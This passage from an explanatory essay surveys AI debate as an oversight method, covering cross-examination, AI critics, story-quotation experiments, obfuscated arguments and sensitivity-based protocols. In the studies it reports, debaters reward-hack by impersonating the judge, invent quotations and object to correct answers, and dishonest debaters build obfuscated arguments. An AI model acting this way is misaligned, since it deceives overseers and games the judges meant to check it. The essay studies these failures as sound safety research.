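Alice's two numbers must add up to her total, so if the total is false, at least one of them is false too. Each round halves the range, so a debate about the more than 10^30 numbers of up to 100 binary digits takes 100 rounds. Similarly, a debate about whether exactly 37 of the 10,000 documents contain the sentence takes at most 14 rounds, and the judge opens one document.

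Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE. Their case for debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say has to be tested in each setting.

### Cross-examination with 23 bits of reading

A judge who follows every round of a long debate still has a lot to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduce the reading with cross-examination, in which Alice commits to a whole computation before Bob replies. The computation has s logic gates, each taking two bits and outputting one. Alice claims the final output is 0.

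1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate whose stated output doesn't follow from its stated inputs.
3. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then three more bits, which are the gate's stated output and its two inputs.
4. The judge compares those three bits with the rule for the gate. An OR gate with inputs 0 and 1, for example, has to output 1. If the gate breaks its rule, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice wins.

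(Bob can also win by pointing to the last gate if Alice's own record gives its output as 1.)

For a computation of one million gates, the gate number takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in all. For a billion gates, the judge reads 33 bits.

If Alice's final output is wrong, Bob can expose the error by pointing to a single gate. To find it, he follows her record of the computation from the start until he reaches the first wrong value. The gate that produced this value has the right inputs and the wrong output, so the output can't follow from the inputs. If Alice recorded every step correctly, no such gate exists and any accusation fails.

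The 23 bits are only what the judge reads. Alice still has to write out a million values, and Bob has to check them. Some bits can also take much more work to check than others. To check that none of the 10,000 documents contains the sentence, Alice could combine 10,000 yes-or-no answers with 9,999 OR gates. The bound is then 17 bits, but if Bob names the gate that document 6,212 feeds into, two of those bits are the answers for two documents, and the judge has to read both documents to check them. It would be simpler for Bob to name the document directly.

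Cross-examination also works on the judge's own reasoning. The debaters first hold a full debate. Alice then writes out the computation by which the judge would have reached a verdict, and Bob names one bad step in it. If the question is a million bits long and the judge's computation takes a million cubed steps, the judge reads at most 63 bits.

No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on the ones before, can reach fewer than 2^k different places across all possible debates. If the answer can depend on any of n input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so k must be at least log₂(n). Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who chooses places at random and accepts some risk of error can save only about three bits.

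The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so an honest Bob always finds the bad gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge would still need to read so little if the debaters had limited computing power, or if the judge were a language model whose workings they couldn't inspect. They also ask whether debates between real language models show anything like this pattern.

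### Critique as a one-step debate

A critique is a debate that ends after Bob's first reply. One system produces an answer, and a critic either states a flaw or reports that it found none. "This function crashes when the list is empty" is a witness against the claim that a program has no bugs, and the judge can check it by running the function on an empty list. If the critic reports no flaw, the judge learns only that the critic's search didn't find one.

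In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), an early OpenAI study of AI critics, William Saunders and colleagues gave model-written critiques to people looking for flaws in AI-written answers. Participants found more flaws with the critiques, and the largest increase was in criticisms of coverage, meaning points that an answer had left out. They took only slightly longer, mainly because they had more to write down, and they edited only 15.3% of the model's critiques they used. The study counted flaws found, so more criticism doesn't by itself mean better judgement of the answers.

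McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find errors in code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug. Without these known bugs, the people rating the critiques might not have noticed what a critique had missed. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. For errors ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the model-written critique to the human one in 63% of cases.

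CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, more often than people did. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs but also raised more spurious ones. Contractors who worked from CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. Each comment quoted the code it referred to, so the contractors knew where to look and could delete comments they found to be wrong.

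McAleese and colleagues then ran a critic on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, other people reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without critiques rated only 6% that poorly. Part of the gap arises because the reviewers with critiques saw only answers the critic had flagged, and some of them may have believed a critique that was wrong. The comparison also doesn't measure the flaws that remain in answers where the critic reported no problem.

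Later work has focused on making critics more reliable. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes training a critic in two stages, first to tell right answers from wrong ones and then to give helpful feedback, because a critic rewarded only for improving another model's answers performed poorly. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), critiques from weak models improved the answers of stronger ones, and a good critique could help even if the critic had written it about a different answer. Such general advice doesn't serve as a witness to any particular flaw.

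*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker AI judge that can see the whole problem and the proposed answer. The tasks were programming problems and visual puzzles. For comparison, the judge also worked without a critic, hearing only from the system that had produced the answer, a setup called consultancy. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. In those pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than in consultancy, and they rejected right answers about as often. The critic often gave a concrete counterexample, such as an input on which the program failed.

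In the other two pairings, the first and third conditions for debate both failed. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had little to offer. The judge also mostly stopped checking. When gpt-oss-20B was the judge, it worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to show which failure mattered more.

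Arguments after the critic's opening one made no measurable difference to the verdicts. When critics were wrong, they had usually approved a bad answer rather than invented an objection to a good one, so their approval was weaker evidence than their objections.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to play both sides of a debate about maths problems in front of a weaker AI judge. One side, Alice, proposed a solution. The other, Bob, criticised it and was rewarded according to the share of the judge's votes that went against Alice. When Alice was trained to convince the judge without an opponent, she learned tricks such as writing text that impersonated the judge, and her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With Bob, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed there much longer.

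But Bob gained from any objection the judge believed, true or false. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was right. By the end he rarely did, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by limiting how much it could reason, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution. The judge had the solution and could have checked the quotations, but Bob swayed it easily. Giving Alice a chance to reply made the judge more accurate. Without word limits, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length.

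Rewarding Bob for counterexamples encourages him to report real ones, but he has no reason not to make them up unless the judge checks them.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Several experiments have tested debate as a way to delegate a search. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science-fiction stories averaging about 28,000 characters, each with a difficult question and two possible answers. The judges never saw the story. Two debaters who had read it argued for opposite answers and could include short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In the consultancy condition, the judge instead questioned a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time.

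*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters and stories from the same collection. Software compared each quotation with the story and labelled it verified or unverified. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| Study | Debaters | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
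| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In the debates between people, the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so they spared the judge nearly all of the reading. Judges who heard from one human expert saw more of the story, 5.8%, and still did worse. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the wrong verdicts in those consultancies, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest expert. An opponent would have had a strong reason to quote it. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, so judges still depended on that debater to find and present it.

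Debate showed no benefit with GPT-4 in 2023, probably because the model used evidence badly and lied unconvincingly. Khan and colleagues found that selecting for more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, where no one argues the other side. A more persuasive consultant is better at hiding the passage that matters, but in a debate the opponent also gets better at finding it.

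Debate has helped less consistently when the judge can already see the evidence. Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the gains in the story experiments came from retrieving evidence rather than judging it better. This fits the idea that a judge uses debate to delegate the search for evidence, since a judge who already has the passage has less to search for.

In other experiments, the debaters know more than the judge but there is no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy didn't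 help. The accuracy after debate is only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. It is also far below the 84–88% in the story experiments, but the tasks differ too much to attribute that gap to the quotations. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### When the honest side has nothing to quote

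Suppose two debaters disagree about whether the captain in a story ever warned her crew, and she never did. The dishonest debater can quote a line that sounds like a warning, while the honest one may have nothing to quote, because writers seldom mention what their characters failed to do. But the honest debater can show that the line means something else, perhaps by quoting the sentence after it, and can point out that an opponent who had found a real warning would have quoted it.

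The judge then has to decide how much the opponent's failure to refute a claim proves. Michael and colleagues describe two policies. In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, the judge may take that failure as reliable proof of the claim. A more cautious judge treats the debate as an open-world record and decides only when one side has given positive proof. This protects the judge from weak debaters, but it also means the honest side can never establish that the captain gave no warning.

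Some evidence suggests that judges give weight to an opponent's failure to refute a claim. Experts who argued alone quoted 402 characters of the story per round, while two debaters together quoted 362. Michael and colleagues suggest that a lone expert needs more quotations to be believed, whereas in a debate a claim gains credibility when the opponent can't refute it.

An opponent's silence is evidence only if the opponent had a chance to reply, though. In 25% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other's opening statement. If Alice says in that round that the captain never gave a warning, Bob's silence doesn't support her claim, because he hasn't had a turn. The same problem arises in any fixed-length debate if one side makes a new claim in the last round.

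Irving and colleagues built a game in which silence is easier to interpret. Two players see a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge per game. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can reveal the pixel and win. If he doesn't, he has in effect admitted that it is green. The inference is strong because all three conditions for debate hold: Bob can see the pixel, revealing it would win him the game, and the judge can't mistake its colour. They played the game only informally, but found it extremely hard to lie.

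In a second game, the players could not reveal an absence. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit was in an image, taking turns to reveal a total of six pixels to an AI judge, and they could reveal only pixels with ink on them. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random inked pixels. When the players chose the pixels and the dishonest player had to commit to one false digit at the start, the judge identified 88.9%. Without that commitment, the figure was 74.4%, because the dishonest player could change its answer to fit whatever the honest player revealed.

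Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5 was easy to pass off as an 8, for example, because an 8 has ink roughly wherever a 5 does, so no inked pixel clearly contradicts the lie. The honest player could have won by revealing a blank pixel where an 8 would have ink, but the rules didn't allow it. Irving and colleagues think this restriction probably explains the pattern.

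Quotations from a story, like inked pixels, can show only what is present. The main results of both story experiments omit how judges did on questions whose answers depended on something absent from the story. Judges could have done worse on those questions than the averages in the table.

A judge can make such questions easier by saying in advance who has to produce the quotation. If one side says the captain warned her crew, that side must quote the warning, and loses if it can't. This is the burden of proof again. It is safer to apply when there is an opponent who has read the whole story, because a real warning will probably be quoted.

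### Invented quotations reopen the search

The burden of proof stops working if Bob can invent a quotation and the judge can't check it. Suppose Bob quotes the captain telling her crew to turn back, and Alice replies that the line isn't in the story. Her reply is an absence claim about the whole text, so checking it takes the full search that the debate should have spared the judge. Irving and colleagues say that debaters can show the judge small parts of something too large to read, but only if the debaters can't lie about those parts.

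Khan and colleagues tested how much the verified quotations mattered. When debaters could argue but not use the quotation tool, judges were less accurate because the dishonest side could lie more easily. Judges were most accurate when debaters could show them only quotations, without arguments. The researchers warn that without verified evidence, a debater could make up another story in which the wrong answer is right.

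An invented quotation is quick to expose if Bob gives a page number. Even if he doesn't, the quotation tool can expose it by searching the entire story for the exact words in a fraction of a second. This works because the story is a complete record and exact words are easy to match, but the tool couldn't check a paraphrase this way.

Invented sources are harder to deal with, because no program holds the full text of everything published. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 after reading arguments by AI systems that could refer to scientific evidence, but the judges had no access to the articles. If one debater cites a study and the other replies that no such study exists, a judge in that position can only choose whom to believe. With access, the judge could require a DOI that leads to the work.

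A judge must also act on the result of a check. Khan and colleagues told their AI judges to trust only verified quotations, but the judges sometimes believed unverified ones. Having the software remove unverified quotations before the judge sees them is probably safer than labeling them and relying on the judge to ignore them.

Genuine quotations can still mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a debater's framing of true evidence can affect how a person interprets it, so a judge may verify that a quotation is genuine and still draw the conclusion the debater wanted. The opponent can often answer with a witness of its own, such as the sentence the debater left out.

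Discarding everything unverified also puts honest debaters at a disadvantage. A model may have learned a fact in training but be unable to cite the document it came from, and Khan and colleagues point out that no tool can easily verify such knowledge. Under this rule, an honest debater who relies on it loses to an opponent with a genuine but misleading quotation.

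## When neither debater can find the flaw

A debate spares the judge a search only if Bob can find the counterexample. He can do that if he has read the same 10,000 documents as Alice. But a long argument may contain an error that neither debater can find with reasonable effort, even when both know that the conclusion is false. *Debate update*, a 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano on debates between people, calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

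Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no published method can find its factors in a practical amount of time. Suppose Alice claims that it has no prime factors smaller than itself. She picks a number X and splits her claim in two:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no smaller prime factor from X upwards.

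Bob knows that at least one of these is false, but he can't tell which. If he always could, he could factor the number, because each answer would narrow the range until only a factor was left. In the debate about primes below 16, Bob knew which half to challenge. Here he has to guess about a thousand times in a row, so his chance of ending at a factor is roughly 1 in 2^1,024.

"This argument contains no error" is an absence claim about the argument's steps, and one bad step disproves it. A few random checks that find nothing wrong are weak evidence for it, just as they are with the 10,000 documents. Bob's failure to name a bad step is equally weak evidence if he had little chance of finding one.

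Bob can still say that some step must be wrong because the conclusion is false. But a dishonest Bob can say the same about a correct argument. Barnes and Christiano imagine an honest debater who shows that RSA-2048 isn't prime by running a primality test and proving that the test works. The opponent replies that the proof must contain a mistake. In both debates, the judge sees a complicated argument and an opponent who can't say where it fails. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one.

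Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that a mistake in a short proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048, so failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence that there isn't one. But they found no such visible difference in their debates about physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string. They describe how a dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument in these debates. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then argues that the sub-claim supports the answer. After many repetitions, a debater with a wrong answer has collected plenty of useful false premises without knowing which ones they are.

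Honest arguments in these debates were also long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano examined two that each had about 30 parts, even with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single part, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only when random checks would find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because it is short or because it stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong.

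### Writing out every step, or estimating where the error is

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob can then cross-examine it as he did her record of the gates. For an argument of T steps, each honest debater does work roughly proportional to T, while the number of human judgments does not depend on T. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

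They also allow for human judgments that vary from person to person. In their example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes one study and estimates that 75% of people would call it flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks several people and compares the result with her estimate. The number of judgments needed grows with K², where K measures how much a small change in people's answers can shift the conclusion, so this protocol also takes more work when the conclusion is fragile.

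Doubly-efficient debate works for the 10,000 documents because Alice can list an answer for each one and Bob can check them all. It doesn't help when the argument is too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version of an argument that a person can check may be infeasibly long even when the AI's own computation is short. Alice's argument about RSA-2048 would need a separate step for each of about 2^1,024 possible factors.

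In prover-estimator debate, Alice can leave most of the argument unwritten. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob a different task:

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely they are to be true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim on which she thinks Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that sub-claim.
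4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the sub-claim that remains.

Alice earns points when Bob's estimates conflict with each other, or with the person's verdict, in the direction she predicted. Suppose she has split a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can't profit from this because she doesn't know where he is wrong either. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, and needs only estimates that Alice can't improve on. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such estimates exist and that Bob can compute them with not much more effort than Alice, as long as each claim has only a few sub-claims. (The cost grows exponentially with their number.)

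The protocol works for true claims only if Alice can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its sub-claims are slightly wrong. If the argument is unstable, false claims still lose on average, but a dishonest Bob could defeat a true claim by lowering many of the probability estimates slightly.

An early version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which broke its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision lists them as co-authors. The revision shows that the corrected condition is the same as a limit on fractional block sensitivity. The three of them and Jonah Brown-Cohen then built a simpler protocol based on that quantity.

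### Choosing what to check by its effect on the conclusion

That protocol is the subject of *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Li and colleagues set a sensitivity limit ρ and a number of rounds d in advance. Both sides also agree on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote. Each round then works like this:

1. Alice splits her current claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If her answers don't imply the claim under the agreed rule, she loses.
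2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. That sub-claim is the subject of the next round.

After d rounds, the judge decides the remaining sub-claim directly, and Alice wins if she answered it correctly. Bob does not need to know which of her answers is false.

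To define the sensitivity, call any set of sub-claims a block. A block is sensitive if reversing all of Alice's answers in it, and no others, changes the conclusion. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible total weight:

maximise Σ_B w_B, subject to Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1 for every sub-claim i.

The second sum covers only the blocks that contain sub-claim i, so the blocks containing any one sub-claim can have a combined weight of at most 1. The total is high when many separate small blocks can each overturn the conclusion, which means an error could be in any of many places.

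Bob solves a companion problem called the dual. He gives each sub-claim i a weight t_i of zero or more, making the total weight as small as possible while the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. By a standard theorem about linear programs, this smallest total equals the largest total in the first problem. Bob then picks sub-claim i with probability t_i divided by the total.

Suppose a claim counts as true if more than half of 60 published papers support it, and Alice says that 40 do. At least 10 of those 40 answers must be wrong to overturn the conclusion, since 30 out of 60 isn't a majority. Divide the 40 papers into four groups of ten and give each group a weight of 1. No paper is in two groups, so the sensitivity is at least 4. Now give each of the 40 papers a weight t of 1/10. Every sensitive block contains at least ten of them, so its weights add up to at least 1.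 The 40 weights total 4, so the sensitivity is exactly 4. If the conclusion is false and Bob picks one of the 40 papers at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one that Alice got wrong.

The margin matters more than the number of papers. If Alice said that 31 of the 60 supported the claim, a wrong answer about any one of those 31 would overturn her conclusion, so the sensitivity would be 31.

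Alice claims that all n sub-claims are true. Any error overturns the conclusion, so each sub-claim is a sensitive block by itself. Each block can have weight 1, which gives a sensitivity of n. If exactly one sub-claim is false, Bob picks it with probability 1/n.

Suppose Alice claims that at least one sub-claim is true. She names one as true and says the others are false. Reversing only her answer about the named sub-claim leaves none true, so the conclusion fails. Reversing any other answer makes a second sub-claim true, so the conclusion still holds. The named sub-claim is the only sensitive block, so the sensitivity is 1 and Bob always picks it.

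If Alice claims that none of the 10,000 documents contains the sentence, but one does, each sampled check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the error. If she instead claims that document 6,212 contains the sentence, Bob sends the judge to that document and catches a false claim at once. The sensitivity is 10,000 for the absence claim and 1 for the existence claim, and these are also the lengths of their certificates. Li and colleagues note that the dual problem is essentially a known measure of the size of a randomised certificate.

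### The guarantee and its limit

If Alice's original claim is false, Li and colleagues prove that she loses with probability at least ρ^(−d), whatever strategy she uses. The proof follows her false claim down through the rounds:

1. Alice's answers to the sub-claims imply her false claim, because otherwise she loses immediately. The correct answers imply the opposite, so at least one of hers is wrong.
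2. Reversing all of her wrong answers gives the correct ones and changes the conclusion. Her wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block.
3. Bob's weights in that block add up to at least 1, and his total is at most ρ. He therefore picks one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ.
4. If he does, Alice starts the next round with another false claim. The chance that this happens in all d rounds is at least 1/ρ multiplied by itself d times. The judge then rejects her last answer.

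With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. Running the debate 191 times would catch it with at least 95% probability. If each claim had 60 sub-claims, checking every claim at the bottom would take 216,000 judgments.

An honest Alice with a true claim always wins if she can answer every sub-claim correctly and keep the sensitivity within the limit. Honesty is each side's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions.

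Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box, learning a judgment only by asking for it. Suppose Alice's claim is true, every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and a checker asks m of the questions at the bottom, which are all different. However the checker chooses its questions, there is some set of answers that would overturn the conclusion if they were different, and the checker has at most an m/ρ^d chance of asking about at least one of them. If it asks about none of them, it can't tell the true claim from a false one. To be right at least 95% of the time whether the claim is true or false, the checker must ask at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions.

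For the 10,000 documents, this means reading at least 9,000. The bound includes Bob's questions as well as the judge's. It doesn't contradict the earlier result that a judge with an able opponent needs to open only one document, because Bob had already read all the documents in that debate.

### Why a true claim of absence loses

Suppose Alice truthfully says that the sentence is absent. Bob calculates a sensitivity of 10,000, so she loses if the limit ρ is 100. The protocol has to reject her argument because she could make the same one about a collection in which one document contains the sentence, and a sampled check would almost always give the same result for both collections.

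Alice can lower the sensitivity of each round by splitting her claim more gradually. She could divide the documents into 100 groups of 100, then divide the chosen group into single documents. Each split has a sensitivity of 100, but there are two rounds, so the guaranteed chance of catching a lie is still 1 in 100², or 1 in 10,000. She could also keep halving the collection. Each split then has a sensitivity of 2, but it takes 14 rounds to reach a single document, so the guaranteed chance is 1 in 2^14, or 1 in 16,384. The argument about RSA-2048 has the same structure, with about a thousand halvings.

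The real limit is therefore ρ^d, roughly the number of debates needed to catch a lie. If the budget allows 1,000 debates, a claim about 10,000 documents is too large. Alice either splits too widely and fails Bob's test, or reaches the last round with a sub-claim that still covers at least ten documents. The judge could read those ten, but doing so in all 1,000 debates would take 10,000 readings, as many as there are documents.

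The same applies to "this program has no bugs" and "this contract has no loophole" when the argument for them is a long list of parts that must all be sound. Beth Barnes raised this objection in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of the prover-estimator debate protocol. She wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original report on obfuscated arguments, because it excludes arguments in which errors can accumulate, including proofs whose steps must all be correct. The newer protocol accepts the same class of arguments, so her objection applies to it too.

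Rejecting a true claim can be reasonable when accepting a false one would be dangerous. But a verdict against Alice then means only that she failed to support her claim within the limits, and a user would be wrong to read it as evidence that the sentence exists.

### Ways to make the claim acceptable

Alice can make the weaker claim that at most 1% of the documents contain the sentence, while still reporting that none do. If this claim is false, at least 101 of her answers must be wrong, so the sensitivity falls from 10,000 to 10,000/101, or about 99. As the earlier calculation showed, a random sample of about 300 documents will usually expose a false claim. But the weaker claim is useless to someone who needs to know that no document contains the sentence.

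With a complete, sorted index, Alice needs only about three sub-claims, one that the index is complete and two about the gap where the sentence would be. All three must hold, so the sensitivity is 3. But if the judge can't settle completeness with one question, Alice has to split that sub-claim further, and the sensitivity rises again.

Brown-Cohen and Irving report that a stable argument also exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. For an absence claim, these might be several full searches by different people using different methods, so that one careless search wouldn't decide the matter. Somebody has to pay for every search, and the judge has to know that the searches don't share a weakness. The two ships that listened for Flight 447 did share one, because both depended on the same beacons. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether human judges can tell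 when pieces of evidence are independent.

For mathematics and some software, a program can check every step, so it no longer matters that the argument is fragile. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues suggest asking debaters for proofs in Lean when a sub-claim is mathematical, and keeping debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. Proof checking works only for claims that somebody can state formally.

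The lower bound also stops applying if the checker has more than black-box access. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a checker can then verify a computation over a whole database, such as a search for a sentence, with a single prover and no opponent. Any database can be turned into a polynomial of low degree, much as the sum-check protocol does with a formula. If the checker has access to that polynomial, it needs only one of its values to verify the computation. The guarantee holds against a cheating prover with realistic computing power, but not one with unlimited power.

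But, as with the sum-check protocol, someone the judge trusts must process every document to supply that value. Human judgment is even harder to check this way, because nobody has a polynomial that represents it. Li and colleagues think it implausible that such methods could work for human judgment, since the checker would essentially have to "read the code" behind a person's judgments.

Chen and colleagues have a second method that needs no such polynomial. It works for robust computations, whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers are wrong, so the checker can verify just a random sample. They suggest making human judgments more robust by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. That protects against one person overlooking the sentence in document 6,212, but it doesn't make the absence claim robust, because a single document containing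 the sentence still makes the claim false.

A better protocol might use what the debaters know. Barnes hopes for one that can tell whether the debaters would know where the flaw was if an argument had one. A judge could then give weight to Bob's silence when they would know, and ignore it when they wouldn't. Li and colleagues ask whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which theirs largely ignores. Neither idea is yet a protocol with a proof.

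### What researchers have tested

The practical evidence for obfuscated arguments comes from people debating physics. It shows that skilled human debaters can construct them, but not how often AI systems would in training. Barnes lists two reasons why the problem might rarely arise. Obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct for most claims, and there may usually be a compact, stable argument for whatever the debaters know. Geoffrey Irving replied that later experiments on debate and similar methods were too underpowered to detect the problem.

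The three protocols rest on theorems. The 2023 paper's theorem about varying human judgments also has a proof in Lean, which checks the mathematics but not the assumptions about debaters or judges. The 2025 paper recommends ways to train models, such as updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, but leaves the experiments to others. Li and colleagues report no experiments with their protocol.

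Researchers have trained models to debate, but in simpler formats. In an October 2026 review, Carro and colleagues cite one study in which training models against copies of themselves made judges more accurate. In another, training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. We can't tell from either result whether a model would learn to choose arguments with low sensitivity, or how many true claims it would lose because it couldn't find such an argument.

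Testing the sensitivity protocol on ordinary arguments would also require both sides to agree in advance on a rule for combining sub-claims. A majority vote of papers is one such rule, but few written arguments come with a rule like this. Jacob Pfau proposed a dataset to find out how often stable arguments exist. Debaters would see a textbook proof and argue about whether it uses a certain theorem, but the judge wouldn't see the proof. If the proof doesn't use the theorem, the honest debater would have to defend a claim of absence.

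## How the asymmetry changes an audit budget

Most checkers have no debaters to help them. They have a fixed number of hours and have to decide how long to spend on each claim. Suppose an editor has 1,000 citations to check, and 5% of them are fabricated. Confirming a real citation takes 1 minute on average, and ruling out a fabricated one takes 30. These numbers are illustrative, since no study has directly compared the two times. The total is

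950 × 1 + 50 × 30 = 2,450 minutes,

or about 41 hours. The fabricated 5% take 1,500 of those minutes, which is 61%.

If a real citation takes a minutes to check, a fabricated one takes b minutes, and a share f of the citations is fabricated, then the average time per citation is (1 − f)a + fb. Fabricated citations take up more than half of the budget once f exceeds a/(a + b), which is 1/31, or about 3%, when a = 1 and b = 30. If only 1% of the 1,000 citations were fabricated, the editor would need 1,290 minutes and would spend 23% of that time on the fabricated ones. At 20%, the total would be 6,800 minutes, with 88% spent on fabricated ones. An extra 100 fabricated citations would add 50 hours of work, compared with less than two hours for 100 real ones.

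### Limiting each search

The editor can save time by limiting each search. Most of the time saved is on fabrications, because a search for something that doesn't exist always runs to the limit. But the editor will then also reject any real citation that takes longer than the limit to find. The number rejected depends on how much the search times for real citations vary. If 900 of the 950 real citations take half a minute, 40 take 5 minutes and 10 take the full 30, the average is still 1 minute.

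| Limit per search | Minutes on real citations | Minutes on fabricated ones | Total | Real citations rejected | Share of rejected citations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 950 | 1,500 | 2,450 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 750 | 500 | 1,250 | 10 | 17% |
| 2 minutes | 550 | 100 | 650 | 50 | 50% |

With a 2-minute limit, half of the citations the editor can't find are real, so the editor can fairly mark them "not found" but not "fabricated". Raising the limit from 2 minutes to 10 takes another 600 minutes and finds 40 more real citations, or 15 minutes for each one. Raising it from 10 to 30 takes another 1,200 minutes and finds only 10 more, or two hours for each one. That is probably too long to spend on a passing reference in an essay, but not on the one precedent that a court case depends on.

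Alternatively, the editor can return any citation without an identifier that leads to a work with the same title and authors. Suppose the 900 quick citations have one and the other 50 real ones don't. Looking up all 1,000 citations takes 500 minutes at half a minute each, and the editor returns 100, half of them real. If the people who cited the 50 real works send a copy or a link for each, and each takes 2 minutes to check, the total is 600 minutes instead of 2,450.

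This rule puts the burden of proof on writers, so some of the editor's saving is only work transferred to them. If the editor returns 50 real citations and writers spend 10 minutes finding a copy of each source, that adds 500 minutes that are not in the editor's budget. The rule is also hardest on people who cite old books, local reports and archives. If ten of them never reply, the editor loses ten real citations, as many as with the 10-minute limit.

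### Floods of reports, and what curl did about them

Fabrications take up checkers' time even if nobody believes them. Checking 80 fabricated citations at 30 minutes each would fill an editor's 40-hour week. A language model can write that many in a few minutes.

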